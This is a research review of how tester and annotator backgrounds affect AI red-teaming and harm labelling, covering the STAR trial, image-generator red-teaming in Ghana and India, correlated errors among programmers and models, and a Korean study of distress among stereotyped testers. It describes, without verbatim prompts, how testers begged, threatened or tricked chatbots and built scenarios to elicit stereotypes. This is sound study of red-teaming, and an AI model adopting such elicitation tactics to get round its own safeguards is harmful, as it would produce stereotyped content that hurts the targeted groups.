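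Including one member of the affected group in a small panel may change little, even when the groups' ratings differ a lot. If White and Black annotators independently flagged the lynching conversation at the rates in Homan and colleagues' data, 36 and 70 percent, a panel of five White annotators would have a 25 percent chance of a majority for "unsafe". Replacing one of them with a Black annotator would raise the chance to 36 percent, while a panel of five Black annotators would have an 84 percent chance. In the actual study, 61 of the 104 annotators rated the conversation unsafe, so a majority vote among all of them would have labeled it unsafe.

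A company could instead act whenever any annotator objects, but this would produce many false alarms. If each of five annotators independently flags 10 percent of harmless cases, the company would act on 41 percent of those cases. It could be more selective by keeping different groups' votes separate and reviewing the cases where they conflict. Fleisig and colleagues designed their model for this purpose. It predicts which group a piece of text targets and identifies cases where that group's likely view differs from the majority's.

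### Who should set the threshold?

Goyal and colleagues argue that the people whom toxic comments are likely to target are best equipped to label them and should determine what counts as toxic. Their results give only modest support to the claim that these people are better at detecting toxicity, because the rater pools mostly differed by small amounts and there was no independent record of which comments were toxic. The argument for letting affected people set the threshold for toxicity is stronger.

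How sure an annotator should be before flagging something depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful case compared with flagging a harmless one. Even a perfect measure of sensitivity doesn't determine this. When annotators miss the hiring assistant's remarks, applicants from the coast lose jobs. When annotators flag too much, the company spends more on checking and may delay its product. If managers in the capital set the threshold, they weigh other people's jobs against their own costs, so they have a reason to set it too high. The people who would suffer from the missed cases should therefore decide, or at least have a large say.

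An experiment on decision-making algorithms gives reason to worry that self-interest affects judgments of fairness. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour. A favourable prediction raised ratings by more than describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups lowered them. Someone whom the hiring assistant has just recommended may therefore be too ready to call it fair, but rejected applicants may also see bias in a fair decision.

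False alarms can also harm the group that the annotators mean to protect. Goyal and colleagues cite research which found that Perspective, a publicly available tool that scores text for toxicity, was more likely to mark harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. A low threshold could silence drag queens even if the company chose it for their benefit. This is another reason to let affected people set the threshold, because both missed harms and false alarms may hurt them.

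It is harder to say who should speak for the people affected. Three in ten of the Black annotators did not rate the lynching conversation unsafe, and a company that had asked only one of those people would have seemed to have the group's permission. Táíwò's point about selection also applies, since the people available to consult may not be those with the most to lose. A panel of affected people with different experiences would be safer than a single representative, and the company could publish how much they disagreed.

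Sometimes two groups each have a claim to set the threshold for harm. Maurer and colleagues found that many of the comments naming several nationalities or religious groups concerned controversial subjects, including Israel and the Palestinians. Israelis and Palestinians may both be targets in the same exchange. Each group may consider the other's ordinary political speech harmful, so asking the affected group does not resolve the dispute.

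People from the coast have a special claim to decide how large a difference in scores applicants should have to put up with, but that doesn't give them authority over every fact. Anyone can compare matched applications to check whether the hiring assistant gives lower scores to applicants from coastal schools.

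## Do testers find more failures when the harm targets their own group?

In what seems to be the only controlled comparison so far, testers who targeted their own group did not succeed significantly more often than testers who targeted another group. But the organisers told all of them which group to target, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison with testers who had to think of the group themselves.

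The comparison comes from STAR (SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming), a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 trial in which 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and 286 annotators judged them. Most of the 313 participants did both jobs. The trial tested both finding failures and judging conversations, and the results for the two differed.

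### How STAR assigned the attacks

Software generated the instructions for each conversation by randomly filling in a template. The instructions specified which rule the red teamer should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. The red teamer then chose a topic or took a suggestion from a public list. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group.

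Attacks could target any of 15 groups: four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), three genders (female, male and non-binary), and the eight combinations of a race with "female" or "male". Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to red teamers who belonged to it and half to those who did not.

Conversations averaged about 16 turns and 12 minutes. The researchers paid people for their time, so nobody earned more by rushing.

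Two annotators then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not) and explained their ratings. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group, which is called demographic matching. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third matched person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations and gave another rating.

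In one case, two annotators disagreed about a chatbot that had told a user, "Remember that not all white women are racist". The arbitrator saw some merit in both explanations but decided that the chatbot was acknowledging the user's experience, not spreading a stereotype. Arbitration gives a lone objector a better chance than a majority vote does, because the arbitrator has to read the objection. But arbitrators never see disagreements of only one step, such as "probably broken" versus "probably not broken", even when the disagreement is over whether the conversation counts as a failure.

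### In-group annotators flagged more

The table shows how often annotators said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule, and how often red teamers succeeded. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: hate speech | 50% | 40–41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotators: stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.33–0.37 |
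| Annotators: both rules | 45% | 38–39% | 0.01 |
| Red teamers: broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red teamers: broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Some cells contain a range because two tables in the paper give slightly different figures. The paper's text also gives the out-group annotators' overall rate as 30 percent, which would more than double the gap, to 15 points. The 30 percent figure is probably a mistake, since the text reports a p-value of 0.01, and a gap that large in the same data would have a far smaller p-value.

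The tables also have a problem. Out-group annotators flagged 40 or 41 percent of conversations under each rule, so simply pooling the two rules could not give the overall figure of 38 or 39 percent. The true overall gap is probably between 4 and 7 points.

The gap was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. The smaller gap for stereotypes may be due to chance, and the analysis does not test whether the two gaps differ. Privilege hazard might predict a larger gap for stereotypes, because outsiders should find open hatred easier to recognise than a stereotype they have never had to live with.

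Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found signs that in-group and out-group annotators objected to different things. In-group annotators more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, which attribute a supposedly flattering quality to everyone in it. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to flag a chatbot that let a user's prejudiced remark go unchallenged. They were also more likely to mention a refusal or a disclaimer when they decided the chatbot had not broken the rule.

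The outsiders judged the responses differently, not just more leniently. They may have relied more on the explicit wording, such as a warning against generalising, while insiders noticed an implication that the warning didn't remove. For example, one annotator excused a list of stereotyped answers because the chatbot had added a warning after each. Another excused a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice, calling it "a story of resilience". The paper does not identify either annotator as in-group or out-group, so these examples only illustrate the kinds of reasoning involved.

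Weidinger and colleagues conclude that matching annotators to the targeted group makes annotation more sensitive. But STAR had no independent record of which conversations broke the rules, so the in-group annotators may only have had a lower threshold for calling something a violation.

The instructions may have made matched annotators more likely to report harm. These annotators were told that people who belong to a group are best placed to judge harm to it, because of their lived experience, and that they were well suited to do so. Someone who reads this may look harder for harm, or feel that they are letting their group down if they find none.

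The two groups also mostly judged different conversations. In-group annotators alone rated 59 percent of the conversations in this comparison, out-group annotators alone rated 24 percent, and both groups rated 17 percent. Annotators averaged nearly 60 ratings each across the whole exercise, so a few unusually strict people could account for some of the gap, as they may have in the Reddit ratings that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed.

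### In-group red teamers did not clearly do better

In-group red teamers succeeded slightly less often than out-group red teamers at getting the chatbot to break the targeted rule, but slightly more often at getting it to break any rule. Neither difference was significant.

This doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. Rough 95 percent ranges calculated from the p-values suggest that the in-group's success rate could be from 9 points lower to 3 points higher for the targeted rule, and from 1 point lower to 13 points higher for any rule. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because each red teamer held about 37 conversations and the calculation treats every conversation as coming from a different person. A large in-group advantage on the targeted rule looks unlikely, but a modest advantage in finding failures of any kind remains possible.

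It is also unclear who decided whether an attack had succeeded. The annotators rated only the targeted rule, while the red teamers recorded after each conversation whether the chatbot had broken that rule or any other. The any-rule figures therefore probably rest on the red teamers' own judgement. If so, they depend on how well testers recognised failures as well as how often they provoked them, because a tester who provoked a slight without noticing it would have recorded a failed attack.

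The choice of judge can greatly affect the measured success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring harmfulness on the same outputs. The choice of scorer and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models seemed more robust.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the targets included White people and men. Privilege hazard is about outsiders missing harms to disadvantaged groups, so it doesn't predict that White men will be especially good at finding harms to White men. If red teamers attacked all 15 targets equally often, a fifth of the attacks would be on White people, men or White men. The published comparison combines these with attacks on everyone else, which could dilute an advantage among, for example, Black women attacking Black women. A simple split between in-group and out-group also can't capture partial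 overlap, as when a Black man attacks Black women, who share his race but not his gender.

Weidinger and colleagues expected in-group testers to know more stereotypes about their own group and so to write attacks closer to those of real malicious users. A success rate doesn't measure that knowledge or realism. A tester who gets the chatbot to repeat one famous stereotype ten times scores the same as one who gets it to produce ten obscure ones, though the company learns far more from the second tester.

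Knowledge of a group may also have mattered less than skill at getting past the chatbot's refusals. The instructions let testers on the most aggressive setting beg, threaten or trick the chatbot, which doesn't require knowing the group. That knowledge might help more on the mildest setting, where testers behave more like ordinary users, but the comparison does not separate the settings.

### STAR told testers where to look

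STAR is a fair test of the prediction that out-group testers will provoke fewer harms than in-group testers even when told which group to consider, and its results don't clearly support that prediction. It can't test whether out-group testers would have thought of the group on their own.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 testers from the coast would think to check the hiring assistant for regional bias, but only 10 of 100 testers from the capital would. Testers from either group who check have a 30 percent chance of finding the bias. Without instructions, 18 coastal testers and 3 testers from the capital would find it. If the company told everyone to test for regional bias, 30 in each group would find it, and a researcher might conclude that background made no difference.

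STAR's data suggest that instructions strongly influenced which subjects testers explored. Weidinger and colleagues sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each of several exercises into 20 clusters by subject. Three clusters concerned racism, gender or race bias, and hatred of demographic groups. These three contained 51 percent of STAR's conversations, 15 percent of those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, and 7 percent of those from the DEF CON event, where testers more often tried to extract passwords and personal data. The exercises used different people and models, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

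In their 2026 simulations with AI attackers, Feffer and colleagues found that the type of harm named in the instructions affected the attacks' success nearly as much as the model under attack did. A typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of model. They argue that finding few harms of some kind therefore partly reflects the instructions.

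Using random instructions, STAR also found that the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about White men, although it was no more likely to produce hate speech about one race or gender than another. Testing race and gender separately could have hidden the problem, as it could have with the face-analysis programs that Buolamwini and Gebru audited. STAR found it because its template combined the two, and a team of any background could have used that template.

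Someone still has to decide what goes into the template. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a company could easily replace "race" with "caste", but it would first have to think of caste.

The trial had other limits. All the participants lived in the United States, and they attacked a single unnamed chatbot in English. The targets covered only race and gender, so the results are not direct evidence about class, accent, religion or disability. Recruitment fell short for Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people. Only about six participants (1.9 percent) were non-binary, so any in-group result for them depends on very few people. The chatbot dates from early 2024, and later models may fail in subtler ways that testers need more inside knowledge to notice.

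### When testers choose for themselves

Some evidence suggests that people's own experiences guide where they look for harm. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), 23 people of varied backgrounds searched Google Images for harmful bias while thinking aloud. They then kept diaries for two weeks and submitted 160 reports, 86 of them from deliberate searching. Their experiences of bias in society strongly guided what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. They also noticed biases that the researchers had missed when choosing the first search tasks.

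This fits the prediction that testers from outside a group will think of fewer harms to it. But DeVos and colleagues did not count how many harms to a group were found by its members and how many by outsiders, and they studied image search rather than a language model.

They invited every man who completed the screening form and still ended up with half as many men as women. Men who volunteer to look for bias may be unusually interested in it, so a count based on volunteers could overstate how well out-group testers would do in an ordinary company.

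The closest thing to a comparison under free search involves image generators. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, where at least 524 students submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them. The researchers compared these with 3,025 submissions to an earlier online challenge that used the same interface. An estimated 57 percent of that challenge's participants came from North America. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), which describes the challenge, reports that no participants in its first round came from Africa.

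The students found failures that the online crowd probably would not have looked for. When one asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, the model drew a White man operating on a sheep. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, and a tester who had never heard of them would not have written the prompt, though almost anyone could see that the picture was wrong. Another student objected to an image of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, because fishing that day breaks a local taboo. An outsider might have produced that image by accident without noticing the problem.

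The overall figures are less one-sided. About 58 percent of the students' prompts contained a culture-specific reference, compared with 74 percent in the online challenge. The online participants referred more to art, while the students referred more to food, ritual, places and social life, and used more languages. But one person submitted much of the online material that resembled nothing in the students' collection, so part of the contrast may reflect that person's habits.

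Rastogi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the testers' backgrounds. The students first attended workshops on AI safety and brainstormed prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. Supervisors checked their submissions, and the research team's feedback encouraged them to draw on their lived experience. Nobody gave the online crowd similar training or asked it to look for harms to Ghanaians. North Americans briefly taught about Ghanaian taboos might have found some of the same failures, and the students might have found fewer without the workshops.

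Other recent work doesn't fill this gap. The Korean participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* built attacks from discrimination they had experienced, but they used the researchers' templates and tested for biases about their own identities. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gave AI attackers invented identities and found that a persona's success depended on its stated motivations, not its demographic labels. The paper warns against treating this result as evidence of how well real members of any group attack.

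A better experiment would randomly assign in-group and out-group testers to one of two sets of instructions, one that names the target group and one that asks only for harms. If coastal testers found more regional bias in the hiring assistant only when the instructions didn't mention region, the outsiders' main problem would be not thinking to look for it, and adding a line to the instructions might fix that. If coastal testers still did better when the instructions mentioned region, the company would also need their knowledge of the coast's schools, jobs and turns of phrase.

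## When does adding a different tester find more than adding another similar one?

A different tester adds most when everyone else on the team would miss the same harms. Another similar tester will often find something new if the current testers each overlook different things, but won't help find harms they all overlook.

Nobody has measured how much the blind spots of real red teams overlap. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, an experiment with people who build prediction algorithms, and computer simulations of group problem-solving.

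### A simple detection model

All the numbers in this model are invented. Ten testers from the capital look for harms that the hiring assistant does to applicants from the coast. Each tester independently has a 5 percent chance of finding any given harm. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the team has about a 40 percent chance of finding it.

Now the company replaces two of the ten with testers from the coast, who each have a 30 percent chance of finding the harm. The chance that everyone misses it falls to 0.95⁸ × 0.7², or about 33 percent, so the team finds it about 67 percent of the time. Hiring from the coast is more efficient here but not essential, because the company could do about as well with 22 testers from the capital, who would find the harm with probability 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 percent.

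Adding a different tester becomes essential if the testers from the capital share a blind spot. Suppose they can't conceive of half the harms, perhaps because they lack the concepts for them (hypocognition), and each has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the rest. Their average chance is still 5 percent, but ten of them now find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 33 percent of the harms, and adding more of them can never raise that above 50 percent.

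A team of eight testers from the capital and two from the coast finds 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, of the harms that people from the capital can't conceive of. It finds 1 − 0.9⁸ × 0.7², or 79 percent, of the other harms. The average is 65 percent.

| Team | Harms found if misses are independent | Harms found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the capital | 40% | 33% |
| 9 from the capital, 1 from the coast | 56% | 51% |
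| 8 from the capital, 2 from the coast | 67% | 65% |
| 22 from the capital | 68% | 45% |
| 100 from the capital | 99% | 50% |

The coastal testers in this model are more skilled as well as different, which exaggerates the value of difference. Suppose they were no better on average than testers from the capital, with a 10 percent chance of finding each harm that people from the capital can't conceive of and no chance of finding the others. A team with five people from each place would find 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent of the harms, which is still more than the 33 percent that ten people from the capital find.

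If ten testers from the capital were twice as skilled, each with a 20 percent chance of finding any harm they can conceive of, they would find 45 percent of the harms, slightly more than the mixed team. But with 40 testers, the more skilled group from the capital would find only 50 percent, while a less skilled team with 20 people from each place would find 88 percent. Shared blind spots therefore matter more than average skill when a team is large or has plenty of time, because skill only helps people find the harms they can conceive of.

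The model leaves out conversation between testers. A coastal tester who mentions accents at the first meeting could remove the blind spot for everyone, and would then contribute far more than their own discoveries. The model also counts coastal testers as insiders for every harm under study, but they would be outsiders for harms to disabled applicants, and might share a blind spot there with their colleagues from the capital.

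### People who work separately can make the same mistakes

Engineers have sometimes tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. This works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

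Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss. The researchers ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Unrelated failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

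Some of the mistakes were easy to make. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others.

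Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. If so, a more varied group would not help much with those parts. Dialect prejudice in language models may be an example, since a tester of any background would struggle to detect it from a single answer.

Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Other teams have since replicated the main result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the tool, the underlying model and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed initial screening produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected by chance. In more than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different tools, both programs failed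 on exactly the same inputs.

But combining programs still helps when they share some of their mistakes. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs' outputs by vote in groups of three, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. A red team's task is easier than a voting system's because only one member needs to find a harm.

### Different methods find different faults

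A study of railway signalling software is closer to red-teaming, because its participants searched for planted faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed results from 63 computer science students, of whom 27 had learned to check the code by reading it and 36 to test how the program behaved. Each of two programs contained eight planted faults.

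In one program, 94 percent of the students who tested its behaviour missed a fault that only 15 percent of the code readers missed. Another fault escaped 81 percent of the code readers but only 28 percent of those who tested behaviour. Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate how many faults a pair of students would miss:

| Pair | Faults missed in this program | Faults missed in the other program |
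|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Two behaviour testers | 32.9% | 28.2% |
| One of each | 17.9% | 19.9% |

The calculation depends on how far the two people's misses overlap:

share missed by both = (average share A misses × average share B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. In the first program, code readers missed 44.0 percent of faults on average and behaviour testers missed 49.3 percent. If their misses were independent, a code reader and a behaviour tester would both miss 21.7 percent of faults on average, the product of the two rates. The covariance of −3.8 percentage points lowers this to 17.9 percent. For two code readers, the covariance is positive unless every fault is equally hard to find, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their misses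 were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that if repeating either of two methods would work equally well, using each once works better. But if one method is much stronger than the other, using it twice may find more than using each once, so a different tester isn't always the better choice.

All the participants in this study were computer science students, and the differences that helped came from their training. A company can create that kind of variety by assigning different tasks to people with similar backgrounds.

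### Do errors follow demographic lines?

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with about 400 AI engineers. About 80 percent were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

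The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to one of four conditions:

1. training data with a realistic bias in who was included;
2. training data without this bias;
3. the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
4. the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for the bias.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data in their registration of the experiment as a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, with a selection biased against women. Within each condition, they also randomly varied the rewards for accuracy. They knew everyone's real test scores, so they could measure errors directly, and they changed only an applicant's gender to see whether the prediction changed.

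Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data produced less biased algorithms, and about a third of the benefit came from their extra effort. The reminder made predictions more accurate by making them less erratic, but it didn't make them less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who had only the reminder.

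Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased algorithms. VentureBeat misread this result and later corrected its headline and article. The corrected version describes individuals as "more or less equally biased". However, the comparison is weak for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5 percent of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, with about five in each condition.

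However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, most clearly for gender. Two men's errors were more likely to match, so averaging their predictions did less to cancel them out. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved the result because the two were equally accurate but their errors were unrelated.

The four-page summary of the experiment doesn't give the size of these correlations, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose each engineer's predictions are typically off by 10 points. The average of two engineers' predictions will typically be off by 7.1 points if their errors are unrelated, 8.7 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10 points if the errors are identical.

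This is the best experimental evidence that a mixed team can do better even if none of its members is less biased. But the improvement was in accuracy, and the summary doesn't report that mixed pairs were less biased. Engineers who shared the same skewed data could all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging would not correct that. The engineers in the experiment were building algorithms, so the result may not carry over to searching for harmful outputs.

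### Can diversity beat ability?

If similar people make similar mistakes, a company might do better to hire a varied team than the highest scorers on a red-teaming test. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The problem solvers in their simulation are simple search rules. Each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value, and the aim is to reach a high one. A rule consists of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each length in turn, jumps ahead if the new point has a higher value, and stops when no jump helps. The next rule in the group then continues from that point.

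Groups of ten randomly chosen rules reached an average value of 94.53, while groups of the ten rules that did best individually reached 92.56. The best rules tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summed up their finding as "diversity trumps ability" and also proved a theorem meant to explain it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She points out that it relies on unlimited copies of each problem solver. If there are six kinds of problem solver, 50 picked at random will almost certainly include all six. The best 50 out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, and together they can do no more than one copy. The theorem assumes that all six kinds together always solve the problem and that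 the best kind alone sometimes fails, so the mixed group is bound to win.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but disputed what it meant. Groups chosen to maximize Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than a typical random group, so she concluded that randomness had helped rather than diversity.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues defended part of the original result. In their replication, the random group won on 97.6 percent of 1,000 landscapes, and they note that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. But they found that the "best" rules were mostly lucky, since a rule that did well on one random landscape was no more likely to do well on another. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups.

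Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proved an opposing theorem in which ability beats diversity if a group can't include copies of the same problem solver, though he accepts that diversity can matter. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

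Two of the theorem's assumptions are especially doubtful for red-teaming. The first is that whenever one problem solver gets stuck, somebody else in the pool can make progress. If every applicant for a testing job comes from the capital, a team picked at random from them may not include anyone who would think of regional bias. The second is that everyone recognises a better solution when they see one. But a coastal tester might get the model to produce a politely worded slight and show it to colleagues who see nothing wrong with it.

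Grim and colleagues' result suggests that whether a different tester finds more than another similar one may depend on the task. Skill at getting past a chatbot's refusals probably carries over from one harm to another, so a company has good reason to hire experts for it. Knowledge of which school names lower an applicant's score is less likely to carry over.

Hong and Page limited their claim to functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They thought race, gender and age might influence these differences, but warned that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust.

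### When demographic variety adds nothing

Demographic diversity helps a team find harms only if it adds knowledge or search habits that the team lacks. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reviews earlier research and reports that functional diversity generally improves group performance, while studies of demographic diversity have mixed results.

A different tester might not find more than a similar one if both have the same training. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners in eight countries, and nearly all approached red-teaming in the same way. Someone from a ninth country with the same computer science degree might not approach it differently.

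Shared AI tools could also make testers from different backgrounds think alike. If eight testers from eight countries all ask a chatbot which harms to test for, they may end up with much the same list. Using different models may not solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, but also if they were more accurate.

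A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A red team that uses several models should therefore check unusual suggestions instead of keeping only the popular ones. But these studies tested forecasts and answers to questions, so they don't show how much models' lists of harms overlap.

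Shared instructions can also cancel out a difference in background. If they restrict everyone to race and sex, a coastal tester may have no chance to use what they know about regional bias. If they name the target group, outsiders may do as well as its members, which could be why STAR found no significant difference in attack success. In the detection model, if coastal testers also had a 5 percent chance of finding each harm, independently of the other testers, replacing two team members with coastal testers would leave the team's chance at 40 percent.

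Finally, testers' knowledge may not match their demographics. If 25 percent of testers in the capital know the coast well, perhaps because they have relatives there, a random team of eight has a 90 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.75⁸). If only 1 percent do, the chance is about 8 percent. A company would have much more reason to recruit from the coast in the second case, but it can't tell which case applies from its testers' home addresses.

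## What happens when affected people are recruited as testers?

People who have lived with a harm can use that experience to write test cases that an outsider might not think of. But the work can upset them, and they seldom have any say over whether the developer fixes what they find. None of the exercises below compared affected testers with outsiders doing the same task, so they can't show which group would have found more problems.

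### Testing for a stereotype about oneself

The most detailed account is *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, from the South Korean university KAIST. Researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean term for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers may rate these graduates lower for identical work, and they also face stigma in dating and marriage.

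Prejudice against regional universities can pass for a fair judgement of merit, because students are supposed to earn their university places through effort. But family income and location also affect who gets into an elite university. Someone with a degree from a Seoul university could easily mistake a slight against a regional one for plain fact, which makes this prejudice a good subject for studying privilege hazard.

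The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants had to describe discomfort the stereotype had caused them. After 20 minutes of training, participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about regional universities. They could adapt templates provided by the researchers.

Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful (63 percent), 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Because participants made these judgements themselves, the success rate depends on their threshold for harm as well as on the chatbots' behaviour.

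Many of the scenarios came from participants' lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor wondered how these parents talked in private and built an attack around one of them. Other participants used job interviews, blind dates and family meals. An outsider would probably have thought of a job interview, but perhaps not of the tutor's scenario.

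Participants also objected to remarks that an outsider might have let pass. The harmful behaviour they noted most often was assuming that regional universities were inferior (35 instances), followed by describing discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it (27 instances). They consistently judged answers harmful when a chatbot took discrimination for granted and advised them to overcome it by themselves, though a graduate of a Seoul university might see the same answers as sensible career advice.

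One participant said that without having experienced the stereotype, "you can't ask deeper questions". That may be true, but the study had no out-group testers for comparison. Most participants were surprised by how readily the chatbots produced stereotypes, so eliciting them may not require much inside knowledge. Graduates of Seoul universities using the same templates might have recorded as many successes, or fewer.

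Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). But participants judged their own attacks, so the more sensitive ones may just have counted more of the answers as harmful. The paper doesn't report what the chatbots' developers already knew about this stereotype or whether they fixed anything.

### What the work did to the testers

Participants filled in questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

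| Measure | Change | Size of change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86 percent of people became more distressed. Stigma consciousness is how much people expect others to judge them by a stereotype, and collective self-esteem is how highly they regard their own group and think others do. The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain result, because its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it was one of ten such comparisons.

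Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants described a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One said that when the AI spoke, it felt as though "the whole world is speaking to me", because its training data came from society at large.

Failed attacks could also upset testers. One participant, whose attacks all failed, was ashamed of having used personal experiences to try to make ChatGPT call *jibangdae* students inferior. Another was relieved when the chatbot's answers didn't support the prejudice. The researchers suggest that red teams also count safe answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without getting a chatbot to produce insults about them.

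The study can't show how much of the distress came from seeing insults to one's own group, because no participant tested for a stereotype about another group. Spending 45 minutes provoking any kind of abuse might upset people. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so the distress may have passed within an hour or lasted for weeks.

Many participants nevertheless described a new sense of agency. They had relied on AI without thinking of attacking it, and now saw themselves as protecting other people from it. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short. But none of the questionnaires measured agency, and neither positive emotions nor personal self-esteem rose. The evidence for empowerment is what volunteers told the researchers soon after the task. That evidence, particularly the wish to carry on, deserves some weight, but less than the measured rise in distress.

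The researchers took more care of participants than a company might. They paid each participant $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour, and promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and participants could have free counselling for a week afterwards. The researchers didn't test which of these safeguards helped.

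The researchers also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. This was probably right, but it may have excluded people with some of the worst experiences, who might have known about harms the others didn't. A company could interview such people about what to test without asking them to provoke abuse.

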